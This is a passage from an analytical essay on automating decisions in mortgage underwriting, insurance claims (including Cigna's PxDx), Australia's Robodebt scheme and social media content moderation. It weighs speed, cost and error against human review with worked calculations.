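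They also found that house prices in different counties moved together somewhat more when separate lenders there used the same system. When Freddie Mac changes a rule in its software, every lender using it changes its standards at once, whereas thousands of underwriters using their own judgement would be unlikely to all change theirs at the same time.

### The systems today

Lenders used Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems to underwrite about two-thirds of new US mortgages in 2023. People still handle many of the harder cases, which take longer. In data from 2018 and 2019, loans that an automated system approved closed almost four days sooner than loans underwritten without one. Loans that the lender made even though the system had not approved them took six days longer, perhaps because they needed a second review.

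In May 2025 Freddie Mac (2025) announced new machine-learning features for Loan Product Advisor, the successor to Loan Prospector, and claimed in its headline that they could save lenders up to $1,500 a loan. It said the lenders that used its automation most produced loans 14% more cheaply and five days faster. But these figures came from a 2024 study, according to National Mortgage News' *Pulte wants Freddie AU savings passed on to consumers* (2025), so they can't measure the effect of features launched in 2025. They also compare different lenders, and the ones that automate most may be larger or better run in other ways.

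Freddie Mac's *2024 Cost to Originate Study* attributes a saving of $1,500 per loan to automation. If that is 14% of the cost of a loan, the full cost is about $10,700. The study also found that the average cost had risen by about $3,000 in three years, twice that saving.

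## Insurance claims and public benefits, where there are days to decide

Health insurers and benefit agencies usually have days or weeks to decide a case. In the US, for example, some treatments need prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives them. A rule from the agency that runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid gives insurers 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven calendar days to answer any other (CMS, 2024). The rule excludes plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers had to meet these limits from 1 January 2026, according to ACR (2024), a professional body for radiologists.

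These requests easily pass the staffing test. If a review takes 20 minutes, even the urgent limit is more than 200 times as long.

For Medicare plans run by private insurers, the new rule halved the limit for standard requests, which had been 14 days, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A plan can meet the shorter deadline by doing extra work once to reduce its backlog, without doubling its number of reviewers. Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests a day and takes the full 14 days to answer each one. By Little's law, it has 14,000 requests pending. To answer within seven days, it must reduce that to 7,000. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the other 7,000 takes about 2,300 extra hours, or 16 people for a month. After that, the plan needs roughly the same staff as before, about 42 people on duty each day.

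### How a claim gets paid or refused

A claim is a bill for care that the patient has usually already received. The doctor's office sends the insurer one code for the diagnosis and another for the treatment. Software can check that the patient has insurance, that the codes are valid and that nobody has billed twice for the same thing. If the claim passes these checks, the insurer can pay it without anyone reading it.

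Medicare and Medicaid automatically block claims with the wrong codes, but this coding check doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. To decide whether a patient needed a treatment, an insurer typically has a nurse screen the claim and then refers it to a medical director, a doctor who works for the company. If the medical director refuses, the patient can appeal to the insurer and, under many plans, to an independent reviewer.

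The industry group CAQH (2025) estimates that US medical providers and insurers exchange 68.8 billion administrative transactions a year, or about 2,200 a second. The total includes checks of insurance coverage, payments and questions about late claims, so the number of claims is much smaller. A transaction costs the provider an average of $8.03 by hand and $2.65 electronically.

Most of this saving doesn't require a machine to decide anything. About 98% of medical claims already reach insurers electronically, compared with 40% of prior authorization requests. Sending a request electronically instead of by fax, email or post saves the provider 15 minutes, according to CAQH (2026), even if a person at the insurer still reads it.

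Automatic payment also helps because late payment harms clinics, which have to pay their staff while they wait, and patients, who may have to pay the bill first and claim the money back. In February 2024 a ransomware attack shut down systems at Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between providers and insurers. Clinic staff had to submit claims by hand, and insurers made advance payments while they worked through the backlog. The backlog at one unit of the insurer UnitedHealth was $14 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by CAQH.

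### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

Cigna's PxDx software uses a list of the illnesses for which the company considers each test or treatment acceptable. If a claim's diagnosis isn't on the list for that treatment, the software marks the claim for refusal. Former employees said that a medical director then signs the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

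One of these refusals went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had bone pain. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to show without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

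At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or the work of about 170 full-time doctors for two months. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, those longer reviews would have cost $25 a claim, or $7.5 million in total. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team designed PxDx, objected to manual reviews because of their cost, saying they would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more medical directors. The patients had already received their care, so Cigna had no medical emergency to respond to.

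Before PxDx made it cheap to refuse claims, Cigna avoided the cost of reviews by paying many small claims without looking at them. Former executives said that refusing a claim the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, often as much as the claim itself.

In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test that helps detect nerve damage. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, and it added the test. If each refusal had cost a few hundred dollars to process, Cigna would have lost money, so the refusals saved money only if almost nobody reviewed them.

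Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to pay for certain routine screenings faster, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the reviews happen after treatment. The company disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

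Faster payment is a good reason to automate approvals, but it doesn't explain the refusals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said that Cigna had been paying these claims before PxDx. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approves, so the 300,000 refusals can't be turned into a refusal rate.

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. California's rules call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland's insurance regulator said that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with that state's law. A former Cigna official said that the company's lawyers had approved its system, although he and his colleagues thought its legality might be unclear. A regulator needs to know how long the doctor spent on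 a claim and whether they opened the file, because a signature proves only that a doctor took part.

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. They argued that PxDx violates the state's requirement for a thorough review, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. ProPublica later reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had written to Cigna, concerned that its customers were paying for care their insurance should have covered.

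### Automatic approval and automatic denial

The insurer loses money when software wrongly approves a claim, but the patient loses money when it wrongly refuses one, unless they appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Appeals may be even rarer elsewhere, since customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that US insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data reported by PBS News Hour.

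Suppose an insurer automatically refuses 100 claims of $350 each, five patients appeal, and all five win. If each appeal costs $300 to handle, the insurer spends $3,250 handling the appeals and paying the five claims. It keeps the other $31,750 of the $35,000 claimed, even if all 100 claims were valid. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to make its refusals accurate.

If an insurer automatically pays 100 claims of $350 each and five turn out to be invalid, it loses $1,750. Reviewing all 100 claims at $300 each would have cost $30,000. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the reviews would save money only if more than about 86% of the claims were invalid.

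Wrong refusals are also harder to find. An insurer can check a sample of its refusals or automatic payments, as Genworth did with its automated underwriting, but if it relies on appeals to find wrong refusals, it will miss most of them. Suppose 20% of 10,000 refusals are wrong, and 5% of those 2,000 patients appeal and win. The insurer will reverse 100 decisions, so a manager who counted only reversals would put the error rate at 1%.

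A safer design lets software approve claims but sends every possible refusal to a person. Countrywide's CLUES worked this way for mortgages. The design would keep most of the benefit of fast payment, because software would still approve the simple claims.

If a proper review costs more than a small claim is worth, an insurer that can't refuse automatically will pay some claims it doesn't owe, and its customers will eventually pay for them through higher premiums. For the nerve test, the cost would be small, since Cigna's expected saving of $2.4 million comes to about 13 cents a year for each of the 18 million people it now covers. But PxDx applies to many treatments, and Muney believes it has saved billions of dollars. He also said that some of the care it refuses to cover could be harmful. Automatic approval also lets a dishonest clinic learn which codes get paid.

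A wrong approval can also hurt the person who receives the money, if the payer later demands it back.

### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as they earn more. The government overpays those who report too little. To find these overpayments, the Department of Human Services (DHS) compared people's reports with the income their employers had reported to the tax office.

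This comparison flagged about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. They checked each person's file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. DHS didn't investigate the rest because doing so by hand would have taken too much money and staff.

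The Robodebt scheme began with pilots in 2015 and removed most of this work. DHS asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't account for the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then treated the average as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and receives benefits for the other half. They correctly report no income while on benefits. Their employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the system averages to $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If, for simplicity, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates that they were overpaid $200 in each of 13 fortnights. This gives them a debt of $2,600, to which DHS often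 added a 10% penalty.

Averaging gives the right answer when income is steady, but people often need income support because their income is unsteady. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with this law (overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

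In September 2016 DHS went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Each week it now started as many cases as its staff had previously investigated in a year. It planned about 783,000 cases for 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number.

The computer system was only part of the reason for this increase. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff had followed the new approach by hand and processed 100,000 discrepancies, five times the old annual number. They could do so many because they no longer had to get pay records from employers. Putting a person back into the process would not have been enough to fix it, because an official who divides a year's income by 26 calculates the same wrong debt as a computer.

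DHS had good reason to expect that many people wouldn't reply, since only about 40% had made contact in the 2015 pilots. Some letters went to old addresses, and DHS had left out its compliance team's phone number so that people would use the website. Some people did reply, but confirmed their annual income without knowing that DHS would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

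The reviews were not urgent. Some of the supposed debts were five years old, and DHS could have spent months investigating each one. It expected 866,857 reviews to save $1.1 billion before costs, or about $1,270 each. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, that would have paid for 21 hours of work on every case. If investigations took no longer than that, DHS could have paid people to do them, unless its forecast was too high.

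The Royal Commission found that DHS's forecast had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. Staff had already investigated the riskiest 20,000 cases from each year, which had probably accounted for most of the money, so the remaining cases were worth less. Much of the work DHS had tried to eliminate came back as phone calls from confused people, and it had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

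In 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and the Federal Court declared the same. The government later agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Information Age (2023) reported the Commission's finding that removing people from the process "was a key factor in the harm it did". The Commission also found that the debts had contributed to the suicides of two young men.

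An outside investigation by Glenn in 2017 had failed to stop the scheme. He criticised the letters and the website but concluded that the debts were accurate given the information DHS had. He noted that about 20% of cases ended with no debt after DHS contacted the person, much as under the old process. But that figure did not show how many debts were wrong among people who never replied.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for the cabinet. The commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated.

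The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies explain in plain language how the decisions work and publish the rules behind them. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. Publishing the rules might have helped a great deal with Robodebt, because seasonal workers could have seen that dividing a year's income by 26 wrongly assumed they earned the same amount every fortnight.

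## Content moderation, with vast numbers of posts and harm that grows while they stay online

Social media platforms have two reasons to automate content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove, restrict or leave alone. They receive far more posts than their staff could look at, and many posts do more harm the longer they stay up. Removing a harmful video doesn't undo the views it has already had. Platforms partly set the deadline for these decisions themselves, because they choose how quickly to show a new post to strangers.

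### From upload to removal

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, describes how software checks a video before it appears. The software compares the video with lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known illegal files, such as images of child sexual abuse. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA instead produce codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture, and they report a match when two codes are close enough. Matching finds only copies of material that someone has already identified.

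TikTok finds new violations with classifiers, models that estimate from a video's images, sound and text how likely it is to break a rule. If the software finds nothing, the video goes live. If it rates a violation as very likely, it removes the video, which happens mostly in clear-cut categories such as nudity. Uncertain cases go to a human moderator, who removes the video or lets it through.

A video that is already online can still reach the human queue if a user reports it or it is getting a lot of views. TikTok says that in 2024 more than 96% of the content its software removed had no views yet. That figure doesn't cover the videos the software missed, which are the ones people are most likely to see.

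### Could people look at every upload?

TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to IT-Online. That implies about 37 billion uploads, or 410 million a day. Suppose a moderator spends 19 seconds on each, the pace reported from India, and works 1,800 hours a year:

410 million × 19 seconds ≈ 2.2 million hours a day

2.2 million × 365 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 440,000 people

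If each video took a minute to review, TikTok would need 1.4 million people to review them all. Up to 78,000 of them would be needed for videos from Europeans, if Europeans upload as much as other users. TikTok reported 5,827 moderators for the EU in 2023.

An available moderator could check each video within 19 seconds, before anyone else saw it, so enough staff could meet the deadline. The obstacle is the cost of checking so many videos. At a hypothetical wage of $10 an hour, each check costs about 5 cents. Moderators would check 200 videos for every one they removed, so finding a violation would cost about $10.60, which is a low price for catching a video of child abuse but a high one for catching spam.

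TikTok gets too many uploads for people to search, but people could still make the final decision on every removal. Software removed 178 million of the 184 million videos taken down. Having people check those 178 million before removal would take about 2,100 moderators at 19 seconds per video, or 6,700 at a minute per video. The company says it already has thousands of safety staff, so this is feasible.

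Letting software remove some videos on its own also spares moderators from watching shocking and graphic material, which is worthwhile even if there are enough moderators to review it all. According to TikTok, its moderators removed 60% fewer such videos over the course of 2024 because software took on more of them.

### Is scale a business choice?

Platforms commonly say they are too large to moderate without automation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* counted hundreds of billions of posts on Facebook and Instagram in three months. The company removed less than 1% of them, and about one removal in ten was a mistake. According to an essay in the magazine Logic, platforms this large always contain some harassment, violence and hate speech, and society is being asked to tolerate this.

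Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms govern speech, questions this defence in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020). He notes that platforms' size makes AI seem "desirable, even inevitable", but argues that even if automated moderation worked, it isn't clear that we should use it. A related reply is that scale is a business choice, since no law requires a company to accept unlimited free uploads from a billion people and recommend them to strangers within minutes. A company that can't moderate what it publishes could grow more slowly, limit uploads or charge for them.

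Making platforms smaller wouldn't be enough, though, because a hundred companies sharing TikTok's uploads would still need 440,000 people in total to look at everything. The companies' work would fall only if people posted less or someone else did the checking, as volunteers do in some online communities. Limits or fees on posting would mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong, since about 99.5% of uploads stay up.

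The argument that automation is a business choice is more convincing for removals. A platform that lets software delete posts without human review, whatever its size, has usually decided that the review isn't worth the money.

### What the EU's records show

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they restrict a post. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analysed 439 million of these statements from eight large platforms, covering September 2023 to January 2024. They conclude that platforms enforced the "vast majority" of decisions automatically, but give no overall percentage. TikTok filed 235 million of the statements, so an overall figure would mostly reflect TikTok's decisions.

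They also found that automation was associated with faster decisions. TikTok relied more on manual detection in France, where its median decision took more than 30 days. YouTube's median sometimes exceeded 100 days, and delays were much longer when people reviewed the content.

This is weak evidence that people are slow, because the researchers measured each delay from the date of the content to the date of the decision. A delay can include weeks in which nobody had noticed the post, as well as time in a queue. Platforms also tend to send people the cases that software can't settle. If moderators received only the hardest 5% of cases, human decisions would take longer than automated ones even if the moderators were very quick.

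The database has other limits. Platforms write their own entries, which don't link to the posts or state what language the posts are in, so outsiders can't check whether a decision was right. X (formerly Twitter) recorded all its decisions as manual and made on the day it detected the content, although it mentions automated tools in its own transparency reports.

These problems continued after the EU introduced a common format for platforms' reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first of those reports with 630 million database entries from July to December 2025.

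| Platform | Entries | Automation according to the database | Automation according to the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | No decisions fully automated | Extensive |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Similar |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partly automated | Mostly fully automated |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none | Gives accuracy rates for automated systems |

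Some of the gaps may come from different definitions. If software finds a post and applies a penalty that a person once chose for all such posts, one team might call the decision fully automated and another might not. The gaps are too large to calculate a reliable share of automated decisions across all platforms.

### What TikTok's 93.8% means

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those decisions later proved correct. A year earlier, TikTok had reported 21.2 million removals, according to the same site's *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the new one included comments for the first time.

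Trujillo and colleagues list the same two numbers under different names. They call 93.8% recall, the share of violations a system catches, and 97.6% precision, the share of posts it flags that are violations. If TikTok's software really caught 93.8% of all violations, that would be impressive.

TikTok's third figure, an accuracy of 91.8%, makes this unlikely. Suppose all three figures come from the same set of posts. For every 100 violations in that set, the software missed 6.2 and wrongly flagged about 2.3 harmless posts, making 8.5 mistakes. An accuracy of 91.8% means 8.2 mistakes per 100 posts. Violations must therefore make up 8.2 ÷ 8.5, or about 96%, of the set, whereas TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads.

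TikTok probably measured its software mainly on posts it had already identified as violations. If so, 93.8% is the share of known violations that software handled, much as the press reported, and it doesn't measure how many violations nobody found.

### How quickly posts find an audience

Removing a post the next day does little good if most people who will see it already have. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) found that a tweet's views per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting. The median tweet got half its views in about 80 minutes, and about 95% of tweets got almost no views after a day. YouTube news videos keep drawing views for longer, but *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) found that a quarter of them got half of their first day's views within four hours.

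If a tweet's views fade at a steady rate, the share still to come *t* minutes after posting is

2^(−*t*/80)

Removing the tweet after an hour would prevent 59% of its views. After three hours, removal would prevent 21%, and after a day almost none.

Studies suggest that Facebook often removes posts late. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that posts had already received more than three-quarters of their expected engagement, such as likes and comments, when Facebook removed them. A later study by Laura Edelson and colleagues estimated that removal prevented only 24% to 30% of engagement, according to Northeastern University (2025). Most of the removed posts in that study were spam, so the figures may not apply to more serious violations.

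In the 2023 study, 61 of the 3,843 posts that Facebook removed were viral, and these 61 accounted for about 44% of the engagement that removal prevented. Facebook also took longer to remove them than other posts. Checking popular posts first could therefore do much more good than speeding up every removal equally.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long posts stayed up in the EU before platforms removed them as illegal. The average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Copyright cases made up 92% of YouTube's total, and its average for hate speech was 12 days. Most platforms reported a median response time of less than a day once someone notified them, so much of the delay probably came before anyone flagged the post.

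Truong and colleagues also simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removing illegal posts cut their views by about 95% or more when removal took less than nine hours on average, and by about 60% when it took a day.

Those results look optimistic compared with the Twitter measurements. With an 80-minute half-life, the average view comes about 115 minutes after posting. If removals come at random times, on average nine hours (540 minutes) after posting, they prevent only 115 ÷ (115 + 540), or 18%, of views. Illegal posts may spread for longer than a typical tweet, and removing one also prevents later reshares, but the gap is large enough to make the simulation's exact thresholds doubtful.

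### Platforms control the speed of the feed

Edelson argues that moderation has to work at the same speed as the algorithm that recommends posts. A platform can do this by moderating faster or recommending more slowly.

TikTok could let any video reach 1,000 people but require a human check before recommending it more widely. If 1% of uploads reached that limit, the checks would take about 4,400 moderators at 19 seconds per video, or 14,000 at a minute per video. Checking every upload would take about 440,000 or 1.4 million moderators. Truong and colleagues similarly suggest that platforms show doubtful posts to fewer people until someone has assessed them. TikTok already sends some popular videos for a second review, but it could do so earlier.

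Slowing recommendations delays harmless posts too. A warning about a wildfire is most useful in its first few minutes, and a popular musician would not want every song to wait in a queue. A limit of 1,000 views does little for someone whose intimate photos have reached twenty colleagues. Such a limit works best for harm that depends on a large audience, such as the harm from false rumours or dangerous stunts.

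### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. According to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), fewer than 200 people watched live and none of them reported it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after it ended.

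A moderator watching the stream would have recognised a shooting within seconds, so 17 minutes was enough time for a person to stop the broadcast. But without a report, moderators had no particular reason to look at that stream. To catch it, Facebook would have needed people to watch every live stream, or software to flag it for review.

*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) says that Facebook removed the video of the Christchurch attack within minutes of hearing from the police, when it had about 4,000 views. Someone had already posted a link to a copy on the forum 8chan before anyone alerted Facebook, so even an instant response would have come too late to contain the video.

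Over the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies as people tried to upload them and removed about 300,000 more that had got through, a total of about 17 copies a second. At 19 seconds each, reviewing all 1.5 million would take about 7,900 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 990 people. Facebook could probably have found that many people, since it reported 1,362 moderators for the EU alone in 2023, according to Papaevangelou and Votta.

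Those people couldn't have found the copies among all the other uploads. Software could because it had an original to compare them with, but it still missed about one in five of the copies that Facebook eventually found. During the live broadcast there was no original to match against, and a person would have understood the video better than software could. Matching became far more useful after the attack, when the problem was volume.

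### Which legal deadlines could people meet?

Laws on removal usually start the clock when someone notifies the platform, rather than when the post appears.

| Law | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | 1 hour | An order from a national authority |
| India's 2026 rules | 2 hours | Certain complaints, including those about intimate images |
| India's 2026 rules | 3 hours | An order from a court or the government |
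| Germany's former NetzDG law | 24 hours if obviously illegal, otherwise 7 days | A complaint |
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | A valid request about an intimate image posted without consent |

A trained person could meet all of these deadlines for a single post. The EU's one-hour limit is the shortest, but the authority has already decided that the post is terrorist content, so the platform mainly has to find it and take it down, which takes a few minutes. Having one person available around the clock requires five full-time employees working 37.5 hours a week. Meta could easily afford this, but someone who runs a small forum alone can't provide that coverage.

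India's limits leave less time to spare when a complaint requires judgement. TikTok's median time to act on reports of illegal hate speech in the EU was 3.05 hours, according to Social Media Today, so at least half of those reports would have missed a three-hour deadline. People might still have been able to meet it. TikTok received 56,549 such reports in six months, or about 307 a day, and 11 full-time people could review that many at ten minutes each.

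Moderating in several languages raises that number a great deal. A moderator who reads only Finnish can't help with a rush of reports in Greek, so each language needs its own queue. Staffing one desk around the clock in each of the EU's 24 official languages takes about 108 full-time moderators. Most of them would often be idle, but a company of TikTok's size could still afford them.

The Take It Down Act gives a platform 48 hours to act on a removal request, which is enough time to check it properly and to get through a moderate rush of requests. The law also requires the platform to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, and on a large platform only software can search for those.

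None of these limits covers the time before anyone notices a post. A post that spread as fast as a typical tweet would get most of its views before a three-hour deadline passed, even if someone complained immediately. Shorter deadlines can still help the victim when an intimate image is posted, since every additional viewer matters, but they can't make up for slow detection.

Short deadlines can also lead platforms to remove legal posts. If a company faces a fine for acting late but none for removing too much, its safest choice is to delete anything doubtful. Papaevangelou and Votta warn that demands for faster action encourage more automation, which increases the risk of missing important context. France passed a 24-hour limit in its 2020 Loi Avia, but the Constitutional Council struck it down. According to Truong and colleagues, the council objected that it often isn't obvious whether a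 post is illegal, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge.

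## Cheaper reviewers abroad or machines

Many of the people who review posts for US platforms work in the Philippines, India or Kenya. A post reaches them in a fraction of a second, then waits in a queue until someone is free. A company that accepts this wait uses reviewers abroad because they are cheaper or because it can't hire enough people at home, not because people react too slowly.

This reasoning only works if the reviewer decides the case. If software decides immediately and someone abroad labels the case afterwards to train the software, we can't tell from the arrangement whether a person could have met the deadline.

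### Wages and contracts

Adrian Chen, who visited moderators in Manila for Wired in 2014, reported that a new American moderator could earn more in an hour than an experienced Filipino moderator earned in a day. Facebook sent African posts to Nairobi, where the outsourcing company Sama reviewed them from 2019 until it stopped moderating content in 2023.

Sama also labelled text for OpenAI. Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme material to train an early ChatGPT model, according to a 2023 *Time* investigation cited in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation. *Time* also reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for this work, in contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Sama said the fee covered managers, quality checks and infrastructure as well as wages.

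American reviewers cost several times as much as reviewers abroad. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the consultancy Accenture charged Facebook $50 or more an hour for a US moderator, while starting pay in some US cities was $18 an hour. It also reported that Accenture's contracts with Facebook were worth at least $500 million a year.

The table compares the cost of a one-minute decision at these rates with the cost of using a hypothetical machine, which is $2 million a year plus 3 cents a case for running costs and extra mistakes. The last column uses the break-even formula from earlier.

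| Reviewer | Cost per hour | Cost per decision | Machine is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, contractor's fee | $50 | 83 cents | 2.5 million cases a year |
| US, wage only | $18 | 30 cents | 7.4 million |
| Kenya, contractor's fee | $12.50 | 21 cents | 11 million |
| Kenya, wage only | $2 | 3.3 cents | 600 million |

At a wage of $1.80 and no overheads, the machine would never pay for itself. But a platform pays the contractor's fee, and TikTok receives 11 million uploads in about 40 minutes. For a company that large, the machine's fixed cost hardly matters. The machine is worth buying if its running costs and the cost of its extra mistakes total less than 21 cents a case, or 83 cents if the alternative is a reviewer in the US. Cheap labour abroad can therefore keep people in the job for longer, because the machine has to be better to save money.

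Reviewers abroad cost more than their hourly rate. Suppose a reviewer needs $2,000 of extra training in American slang and politics. This adds about 2 cents to each decision if they stay for a year, and about 4 cents if they leave after six months.

Misunderstandings can cost much more than training. If each mistake costs the platform $5, the Kenyan reviewers stop being cheaper once they make about 12 more mistakes per 100 decisions than the Americans. But much of the harm from a bad decision falls on users. If each mistake costs the platform only 50 cents, the Kenyan reviewers are cheaper even if they get every decision wrong.

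### Amazon's shops without checkouts

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers take what they want and leave. Cameras and shelf sensors track what each customer picks up, and Amazon charges the customer afterwards. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 about 700 of every 1,000 sales had needed human review, compared with Amazon's target of 50.

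Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said the reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the software and checked only a small minority of visits, when the system couldn't determine what someone had bought. It also denied that anyone in India watched shoppers live.

The two accounts may partly describe the same work, since a person who labels a video for training has also, in a sense, reviewed the sale. The 700 figure doesn't show how often a receipt had to wait for a person, which is the important question.

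If The Information's account is right, cheap labour made the shops much cheaper to run. If each review took five minutes at the contractors' fees above, 700 reviews per 1,000 visits would cost an average of 73 cents a visit in Kenya and $2.92 in the US. A cashier who earned $18 an hour and spent three minutes on each customer would cost 90 cents a visit. At Amazon's target of 50 reviews per 1,000 visits, even American reviewers would cost only 21 cents a visit. Reviewers abroad could therefore have kept the shops running at a reasonable cost while Amazon tried to improve the software.

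Neither account suggests that people were too slow. The customer has already left the shop, so a reviewer can take an hour to work out whether they bought one yogurt or two.

### Meta's plan to replace reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors over the next few years. It expected the systems to find more violations, make fewer mistakes and respond faster to events. The systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Meta also wanted AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic material. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts.

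The announcement doesn't mention cost, but some of the stated benefits would also save money. Meta says, for example, that the systems can add capacity in any language when needed, so it wouldn't have to pay speakers of each language to wait for work.

Meta said it would deploy the systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* presented this condition as already met.

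In June the Financial Times reported that large language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people. The company hoped to raise this to 90% or more by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the figure to jobs, but the article refers to tasks. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the 90% applies only to certain types of content.

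Replacing 90% of tasks could remove far fewer than 90% of jobs. Suppose that out of every 100 requests, 90 take 40 seconds each and the other ten take four minutes each. If AI handles the 90 quick ones, people still have 40% of the original work.

The Financial Times also reported that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, and its sources said Meta wanted the money to help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason.

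The savings figure is hard to reconcile with what is known about Meta's reviewers. Saving $2 billion a year means eliminating the work of about 22,000 full-time people at $50 an hour, or about 89,000 at $12.50. The Star refers only to "thousands" of outside moderators. Meta's plan also covers the review of advertisements, which may employ many more people, and the estimate could include savings from other work.

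According to heise online, contractors are the first to lose their jobs, because Meta is not renewing some of their companies' contracts. Two earlier rounds of job losses were also linked to the end of Meta contracts, though neither shows that AI took over the work. In 2025 the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona, citing the end of its contract with Meta. More than half of them had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A small union is asking a court to cancel the redundancies, which it calls retaliation. RMIT reports that Meta ended another contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan data annotators without work.

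### Are the machines more accurate?

Meta says that in its tests, AI systems enforcing its rules made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If so, *v* in the break-even formula is negative, and the systems could be worth using even if human reviewers were free.

The 13% is relative, so if human reviewers got 10% of decisions wrong, the AI would get 8.7% wrong. Meta didn't publish the error rates or explain how it determined the right answers, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

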